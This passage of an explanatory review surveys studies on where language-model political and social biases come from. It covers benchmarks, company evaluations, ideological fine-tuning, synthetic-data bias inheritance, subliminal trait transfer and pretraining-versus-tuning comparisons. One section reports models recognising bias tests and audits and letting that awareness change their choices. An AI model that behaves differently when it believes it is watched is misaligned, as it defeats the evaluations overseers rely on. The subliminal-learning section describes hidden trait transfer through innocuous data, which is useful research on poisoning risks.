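For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American visitors to iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They subtracted the share of people or answers against each policy from the share in favor. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on all but three issues, and differed on average by about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. They were also more extreme than either party's voters on ten issues, but this finding is less reliable because it treats a proportion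 of essays like a proportion of people. A model that always wrote a mildly favorable essay would score 1, the same as an electorate that unanimously and passionately supported the policy.

IssueBench tests free text instead of forced choices, and it largely rules out the possibility that a bias result depends on one odd wording. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify the cause of the bias. All eight models tested were finished chat models, so instruction data is only one possible cause. The political content of Olmo 2's instruction data leans heavily left, which could explain its stances. But Llama and Qwen behave almost identically to Olmo 2, and their instruction data may or may not have the same skew.

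The results also depend on the model used to label the answers. Röttger and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 70B from 13 candidates by comparing their labels with human ones on 500 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across all the categories, it scored 0.77, or 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly". It almost never confused positive with negative, so its labels are more reliable for the direction of a stance than for its strength. However, it was one of the eight models under test. If it tended to label progressive arguments as neutral, it would have missed a progressive slant in all eight.

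Language models that judge quality also tend to rate longer answers higher. This bias matters less when the judge labels an answer's stance than when it picks the better of two answers. But a longer essay has more room for a concession, and a single concession can change its label from "only positive" to "mostly positive". It would therefore help to compare answers of similar length.

### How companies test their own models

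The models tested in IssueBench date from 2024, and all have successors. Companies have since published similar tests of newer models, again using free text and model judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version describes an invasion.

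A version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased) based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral prompts, moderate on charged ones, and strongest on charged liberal ones.

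These scores measure more than a lean to the left or right. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the test was about something other than what OpenAI's talk of objectivity suggested. The list of faults supports that reading, because a model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would score badly even though it favored neither. OpenAI also refined the judge using reference answers based on its own published rules, so a low score means that a model is close to OpenAI's idea of objectivity.

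OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most requests aren't about politics, so that figure would be tiny even for a fairly slanted model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with the chat model Claude in a one-week sample touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI's estimate would mean that less than about one in 575 political responses shows signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it depends entirely on OpenAI's own judge.

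Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the paired-prompt method to politics. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One prompt in a pair might be a request to argue for Democratic health policy, and the other a request to argue for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful (even-handedness), whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly on even-handedness.

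Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, which tells them to be balanced on politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to be politically even-handed. Claude's scores are therefore a poor guide to the slant of its instruction data.

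Anthropic checked its judge by repeating part of the test with other judges. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human raters agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This shows that the judges are consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could share a bias. Asking people is slower but avoids that risk. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discuss contentious topics.

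Anthropic's test and IssueBench also measure different behavior. Most of Anthropic's prompts request a particular side, and a model passes if it serves both sides equally well. IssueBench's neutral framings show which side a model takes when the user hasn't specified one. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request and still praise the tax whenever a user asked for an essay about it without specifying a side.

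Newer Claude models score so high on Anthropic's even-handedness test that it barely distinguishes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by software, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic published scores of 99% for three models in October 2026. The site could not find how many prompt pairs or which judge Anthropic had used. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, two judges from other companies rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals went as low as 82%, so the result can neither confirm nor contradict the 99%.

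### Same answer, different effort

A model might also give acceptable answers but have more difficulty reaching those that conflict with a stereotype. Lee and Lai (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) looked for this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Calvin Lai explains in *When AI Hesitates* (2026) that the number of tokens in those steps serves the same purpose as response time in the IAT.

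The 2025 preprint describes ten versions of the test on five models. In one, the prompt listed men's names, women's names, career words and family words. It then instructed the model to put men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and gave it one name to sort. In the researchers' example, a model used 64 reasoning tokens to sort "Steve" under "career" and 192 to sort him under "family" when the rule was reversed. Both answers followed the instructions, so a test of outputs alone would have missed the difference.

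OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The effect was significant in nine of the ten tests, with average differences of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight tests. In the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai thought its safety training was the likely reason, but they did not test that, and their design does not separate the effect of instruction data from that of other training.

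The extra tokens may not indicate prejudice. All five models also used more of them when pairing insects or weapons with pleasant words, so at least some of the effect may come from any rule that runs against ordinary usage. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argued against treating reasoning tokens as a window into a model's thinking, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reported a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected performance. This objection applies less to Lee and Lai's main measure than to one that interprets the reasoning, because they only count tokens, but they still have to assume that more tokens mean more difficulty. Their task was also limited to sorting single words, so it doesn't show whether the extra effort affects advice or stories.

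The reasoning also showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognized the test, since it mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times. This is a problem for bias tests in general, because a model that is more careful whenever it recognizes one could treat Maria and Mark alike there and differently in ordinary use. Newer models may be better at recognizing tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety audits, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Those audits were not about social or political bias, and Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. Prompts adapted from real users, with misspellings such as "poeem", may be harder to recognize than a famous psychological test.

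## Can instruction data alone make a model biased?

Instruction data alone can make a model biased. When researchers fine-tune copies of one model on instruction data with opposite slants, the copies usually give answers with opposite slants, even on subjects the data doesn't cover. The copies start out identical, so the difference must come from the data. However, most of these experiments used deliberately slanted examples, and the skews in ordinary instruction data are weaker and more mixed.

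### One model, eleven groups of writers

Some Reddit forums are for questions to a particular group. Anyone may post a question in AskAGerman, for example, but only Germans should answer. *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) used 13 such forums to represent 11 groups: liberals, conservatives, men, women, teenagers, people over 30, older people, Americans, Germans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. The title of each post became an instruction and its most popular replies became responses, which gave 11,000 to 20,000 pairs per group. For each group, the researchers then trained a separate adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters added to a model. They used Llama 2 13B and kept its own parameters fixed, so all 11 versions shared the same underlying model.

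When asked for two reputable TV news channels, the German version named ZDF and ARD, the American version named CNN and Fox News, and the Middle Eastern version named Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. On gun laws, the conservative version called for more guns and the liberal version called for a national registry of gun owners. The version for women answered as an Australian parent, which illustrates that data from a forum for women also reflects the posters' nationalities, ages and politics.

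OpinionGPT is more a demonstration than a measurement. Haller and colleagues compared the model's versions mainly by reading their answers, and the researchers' one-word summaries of those answers don't always match the full text. They list the German version as favoring stricter gun laws, although its full answer ends with the question of why anyone would change the laws now. They also ran BOLD, the test built from Wikipedia sentence openings. The liberal version's text about liberalism was negative 26% of the time and the conservative version's 16%, the opposite of what one would expect.

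Another problem is that the prompt named the forum. Llama 2's pretraining data presumably included Reddit posts, so the name "AskConservatives" might have led to conservative answers even without the new examples. Ruling this out would require giving the same prompts to Llama 2 without any adapter. Instruction data is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the differences between the versions.

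### Slanted answers to political questions

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, modelled on Pew Research survey questions, and answer each one twice, once from the perspective of the American left and once from that of the right. After removing questions that touched on other topics in the set, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 question-answer pairs at a time, all on one topic and with one slant.

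GPT-4 labelled the resulting models' answers on all six topics. A model's score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). The table shows the scores before and after training on questions about the economy and inequality.

| Topic tested | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, left-leaning data | Llama 2, right-leaning data | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, left-leaning data | GPT-3.5, right-leaning data |
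|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −1.00 | 0.88 | −0.78 | −1.00 | 0.94 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.69 | 0.48 | −0.11 | −0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.94 | 0.08 | −0.85 | −0.96 | 0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.84 | 0.78 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.96 | 0.39 | −0.82 | −0.97 | 0.70 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.64 | 0.27 | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.34 |

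The first row is the least informative, because the researchers seem to have tested the models on many of the same questions they had trained them on. The other rows show how far the slant spread to other topics. Training on right-leaning answers about the economy moved Llama 2 to the right by 1.22 points on race and GPT-3.5 by 1.52, on a scale only two points long. Training on some other topics had less consistent effects. Right-leaning answers about immigration moved Llama 2 to the right by 0.9 on immigration itself, but about 0.2 to the left on crime and guns.

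A small amount of data was often enough to bias a model. Training on 100 left-leaning pairs about gender and sexuality moved Llama 2 almost to −1 on the economy and race, and to about −0.7 on immigration. With 100 right-leaning pairs, it moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration. GPT-4 both wrote the slanted responses and judged the results, which is a weakness, though Chen and colleagues found that its labels agreed reasonably well with people's. The experiment shows that instruction data caused the bias in the two models tested.

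Comparing models trained on opposite slants matters because fine-tuning can change a model's political answers without giving it the slant the researchers intended. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed considerably from the original model's but were mostly similar to each other. Someone who compared only the Southern version with the original might have attributed the change to Southern culture.

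Slanted data can also make a model worse at representing people who disagree with the slant. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 18 candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections to predict how that candidate had answered yes-or-no policy questions. They first trained each copy with SFT on arguments written by a larger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the candidate's real answers to 48 questions. They held out 12 other questions for testing.

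When the SFT arguments were all progressive, the copies became much worse at predicting right-wing candidates' answers, but not consistently better at predicting left-wing candidates' answers. Conservative arguments had the opposite effect, though they did less harm to predictions for left-wing candidates. Reinforcement learning on the candidates' own answers did not undo the damage. The test was small, and the slanted arguments were written by a slightly newer model than the standard ones, so differences from the standard version may partly reflect the change of model. The contrast between the two slanted versions is more convincing because the same model wrote both sets of arguments.

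### When a model writes its own training data

In the political experiments, researchers deliberately produced a slant, but a developer who uses synthetic data may pass on a bias unintentionally. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this process, which they call bias inheritance, in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write examples, mixed these with real ones, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. They set the share of model-written examples, or "bias ratio", at 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%.

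For gender, the real examples were short professional biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The training set had 3,600 examples, so a ratio of 20% means the model wrote 720 of them. For culture, the set had 2,833 examples, and the real ones came from international opinion surveys. The researchers produced six types of potentially biased text by varying the prompt. The prompts for gender were as follows.

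| Type | What the model had to write |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a man or a woman in a given profession |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of someone of a given age, gender and culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone with a given name |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A biography of the "outstanding" one of two colleagues of given genders |
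| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with each colleague's age, gender and culture given |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only the colleagues' names given |

A seventh, "neutral" prompt simply requested a biography of, say, a nurse.

The effects depended on the task. At ratios of 10% and 20%, the model generally got better at classification tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting spam, vulgarity and hate speech in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish text. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped it generalize. On tasks directly tied to bias, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, its performance fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. Its accuracy at identifying a person's profession from a biography rose for men and fell for women at every ratio and with every type of text.

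The researchers then gave the model equal numbers of men's and women's biographies and asked it to recommend an annual salary for each person. After training on the mixed data, it recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men with every type except contrastive implicit. The biographies described different people, so differences in their careers might explain part of the salary gap, but they don't explain why the gap grew after training.

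For hiring, the model had to choose one of eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman with names from each of the four cultures. After training, it chose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often with almost every type of text. The neutral prompt led to the largest disparities. (Li and colleagues count this as a generation task, but it is really a forced-choice test.)

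Story writing left the model more freedom, because the researchers gave it only a character's name. They then counted the negative adjectives in the story. At ratios of 20% and 50%, the share of negative adjectives rose noticeably for characters with Arabic names. It fell at every ratio for characters with Spanish names.

Repeating the process made the bias worse. In each round, the researchers mixed real biographies with the same proportion of neutral model-written ones and trained again. Over several rounds, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model chose Arabic candidates less and less often. Eventually its accuracy at naming professions fell for men, who had gained at first, as well as for women.

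The direction of the bias varied by model. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with model-written ones. The model then raised its recommended salaries for women, lowered them for men, and chose more women for jobs. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also shifted toward women, while four Qwen 3 models shifted toward men, as Llama had. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training in fairness had made GPT-4o mini favor women and that its own text reinforced this, but did not test that explanation.

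The name "bias ratio" is also slightly misleading, because it measures how much of the data a model wrote, not how biased that text is. A request for a biography of a woman who teaches at a university isn't biased in itself. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, yet men gained more from the training. So the model did not just copy the proportions in its data, as the model in the dinner example did. A higher ratio also meant fewer real biographies, since the size of the training set stayed the same. The change in data caused the change in behavior, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of stereotypes in the new text from the effect of losing real examples.

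### Traits in data that never mentions them

A person who read enough of Chen and colleagues' training data would notice the slant. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. The method has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else.
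3. They fine-tune a student, usually another copy of the same model, on the number lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it often names the owl much more frequently than before.

One explanation is that the instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to produce. The student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, so a change that makes those numbers more likely can also make "owl" more likely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues held that the teacher and student must share a base model, but that later work found weak transfer between different base models.

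Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in some smaller open models but not in Llama 3.1, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard opening message in every prompt. When tested, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that message and 13% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

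Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect requires adapters. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that prefers cats. A student with all its parameters trained named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest possible adapter. But students with large adapters also picked up the preference when big changes to the parameters were penalized, as did students with all their parameters trained when given far more data. The researchers concluded that limiting how freely training can change a model strengthens the effect, whether the limit comes from a small adapter or something else.

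A favorite animal is also much simpler than a political outlook. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the basic method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed for a compound idea, that AI is superior to humans. However, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that social biases can pass to a model through synthetic text that looks harmless.

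### Deliberate and incidental skews

Ordinary instruction data doesn't contain only one side's arguments, so Chen and colleagues created a more realistic mix by combining 1,000 slanted pairs about gender and sexuality with Alpaca's 52,000 general ones. The slanted pairs made up only 1.9% of the total but still shifted Llama 2 substantially on other topics.

That share is plausible. In Ceron and colleagues' audit of Olmo 3's instruction data, the surplus of left-leaning over right-leaning documents was also 1.9% of the data. But the same share probably has a weaker effect in Olmo 3, because its left-leaning documents cover many topics, while Chen and colleagues' pairs all pushed in one direction on a single contested topic.

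Training on Alpaca alone also moved Llama 2 to the left. This is closer to the usual case, since nobody slanted Alpaca on purpose. Alpaca's responses may lean left, or training on them may have taught the model to answer more directly, revealing opinions it had picked up in pretraining.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested training data that a business might plausibly use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of factually defensible answers. A model judge then scored the fine-tuned model's answers on unrelated topics for political slant, from 0 to 1. The first two rows of the table show the effect of training on academic answers to economics questions, and the other rows show the effect of more practical material.

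| Training data | Pairs | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

Training on the economics data shifted the model's answers even on everyday subjects such as vacation plans and food choices. Only the answers to a set of control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Judges from other companies gave very similar results. Even economics answers that the researchers meant to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right of where it started, so a developer who aims for balance may still shift a model.

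The effect was weaker under other conditions. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of general assistant data, the shift from left-leaning economics data fell by about half, and the shift from right-leaning economics data remained significant on only two of ten topics. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, moved 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. The researchers had a model write the answers in the practical datasets with a slant, although they describe that slant as incidental to the task. A company's real workplace advice might have a weaker slant or none.

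OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how an unplanned skew can reach instruction data, though this one involved style rather than politics or social groups. It traces a sharp rise in ChatGPT's references to goblins and gremlins to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given higher rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality.

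OpenAI later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It described a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model's answers become new training data, and that data strengthens the habit. The reward started the habit, not the instruction data. The instruction data plausibly explains why the habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI did not report testing this by training a version without those examples.

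## How much of the bias comes from pretraining instead?

How much comes from pretraining depends on the bias. Pretraining seems to account for most of the stereotyping that probability tests detect, and for much of the difference between models in human-like errors of judgment. Post-training has more effect on a model's stance on contested questions, on which country it favors in a dispute, and on how readily it agrees with the user. The studies measured different biases and made different comparisons, so some of their results seem to contradict one another.

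### Errors of judgment before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three errors that psychologists have long studied in people. One is the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. When both chances are four times as high, many switch to the $3,000, which is now certain, although an 80% chance of $4,000 is still worth more on average.

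In the decoy effect, a shopper who prefers a $130 phone to a better $350 one switches to the $350 phone when the shop adds a third phone that costs more than $350 but is lower in quality than the $350 phone. In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a believable conclusion but is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem.

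Each bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the bias trigger is present, minus the share that pick it in a neutral version. A model that picks the target 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it scores 0.20.

| Bias | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
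| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

GPT-3, T5 and Mistral are base models, and the tuned version of each is in the column to its right. The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger in all three tuned models, but results for the decoy effect were mixed. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning, so instruction tuning must have caused their higher scores. GPT-3.5 also had reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI has not published the details.

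A base model can score low on bias and still choose badly. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last. Mistral's base model scored only 0.03 on the certainty effect, but 0.31 when the researchers put a few unrelated sample questions in the prompt, about the same as the tuned version scored without samples. The base model may therefore have had the bias all along but not treated the original prompt as a choice. The other base models' scores stayed low even with samples. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether tuning creates these biases or brings out ones already present from pretraining.

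### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out how much of the bias comes from pretraining by swapping datasets between models. They chose two base models whose biases had moved in different directions after tuning: the original Olmo 7B, tuned on a dataset called Tülu 2, and T5 11B, tuned on Flan. They fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, three times per combination, which produced 12 models. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the starting values of the new parameters.

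The researchers then scored every model from −1 to 1 on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. A model's 32 scores serve as its coordinates, so models with similar biases lie close together. The models should group by dataset if instruction data determines the biases, or by base model if pretraining does.

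The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, it is:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here a is the model's average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

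Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Only the base-model result was statistically significant. A finer analysis using scores for individual scenarios gave 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant.

Sharing a base model brought two models only about 11% closer, with an average distance of 1.183 compared with 1.327 for models with different bases. Sharing a dataset brought them only about 4% closer. Chance accounts for some of the remaining spread. Three copies of T5 trained on the same Flan data scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns.

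Belief bias is easier to interpret on valid arguments than in the overall scores. Neither base model showed much bias on these arguments before tuning (0.04 for Olmo and −0.03 for T5). After tuning, Olmo averaged −0.20 with Tülu 2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. Tuning brought out a bias in both models, as in the 2023 study, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the dataset.

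The design may still understate the effect of instruction data. The researchers trained adapters, which limit how far a model can move from its starting point. The two datasets also overlap, because Tülu 2 includes material from Flan, according to the breakdown in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral by training all the parameters on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT. This addresses the objection about adapters, but these datasets overlap too, because Tülu 2 contains ShareGPT conversations. Olmo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect attributed to pretraining may come partly from those differences rather than from the pretraining text.

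### A similar test with contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, got a different result on social and political issues. They trained all the parameters of four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five free-form answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

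Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised that share by one point and the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, so two models with different pretraining became alike in this respect after training on the same dataset. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat has this effect because its responses were written by GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking a position.

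In this experiment, the instruction data caused the change, even though nobody had slanted either dataset on purpose. But the main difference was between taking a side and staying neutral, which is smaller than the left-to-right reversals that deliberately slanted data can produce.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with a popular dataset, UltraFeedback, and concluded that it changed the models' stances very little. Most of their results support this, though one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the usually small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses tend to take similar positions. When they built a dataset in which the two responses took different positions, preference tuning could change a model's stance.

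### Taking sides between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each from a different company. Each prompt described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and the model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. They tested 28 country pairs in both orders. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which this usually reversed the answer.

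The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. A score of 0 means even odds, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor. The table gives the scores of the four Chinese models when prompted in English.

| Model | Company | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | 2.91 |
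| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. GLM and Baichuan also shifted toward China but ended up close to neutral, while Yi shifted away. The three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) shifted against China by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models shifted toward their maker's side.

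If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time, so the count alone is not statistically significant. A t-test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032, but seven models are a small sample. The six also include GLM, even though Bladon and Bent suspect that its base version had already been trained on instruction-style data and leave it out when they describe base models as nearly neutral.

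"Their maker's side" is also a loose description. For the Western models, it means only that they moved away from China. Mistral is French, but its chat version disfavored France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favored it only when prompted in French (0.45).

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that their test does not elicit. Mistral's base version gave the two permitted answers, "A" and "B", a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences. This is less of a concern for Qwen's base version, which gave the two answers more than 99%. However, Qwen's chat version was less partial when it could explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing. Its log-odds fell to 0.84, and it split its actual choices almost evenly. A user who asks for an analysis of a dispute might therefore see less bias than the 2.91 suggests.

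For Qwen, post-training probably caused the shift, and instruction data is a plausible source. But the companies have not disclosed enough for anyone to separate the effect of instruction data from that of preference tuning or safety training, or to tell whether they intended the shift.

### Dialects, languages and opinions of countries

Two years earlier, Ryan and colleagues had found evidence for both explanations in one study. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral, chat models built on them, and most of the intermediate versions.

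To test dialects, the study had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one person gives hints and another guesses the word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players, with a gap of around one percentage point. The gap reached 17.1 points in the tuned models. For example, SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Later preference tuning changed much less, so SFT caused most of the gap, although the study can't show which examples were responsible.

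The effects of tuning on languages other than English seem to depend on the mix of languages in the tuning data. About 13% of the Tülu 2 data is in other languages, although its developers meant to train an English model. The model tuned on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got worse at answering questions in six of the nine.

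The researchers also compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Post-training moved every chat model toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, and its chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Meta has not released the version of Llama 2 between SFT and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of those two stages for that model.

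The chat model Starling's opinions about countries followed its base model, Mistral, rather than the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used them to get country rankings from both Starling and the reward model. The reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. Starling's ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers attribute this to how seldom such questions came up during preference tuning, which gave the reward model little influence on Starling's answers.

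### Following a model through training

Several studies in 2026 used models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied CrowS-Pairs and a similar probability test to more than 780 saved copies. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypical sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed fairly stable overall through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words often occur together in the pretraining text, which suggests that models learn stereotypes along with ordinary word associations.

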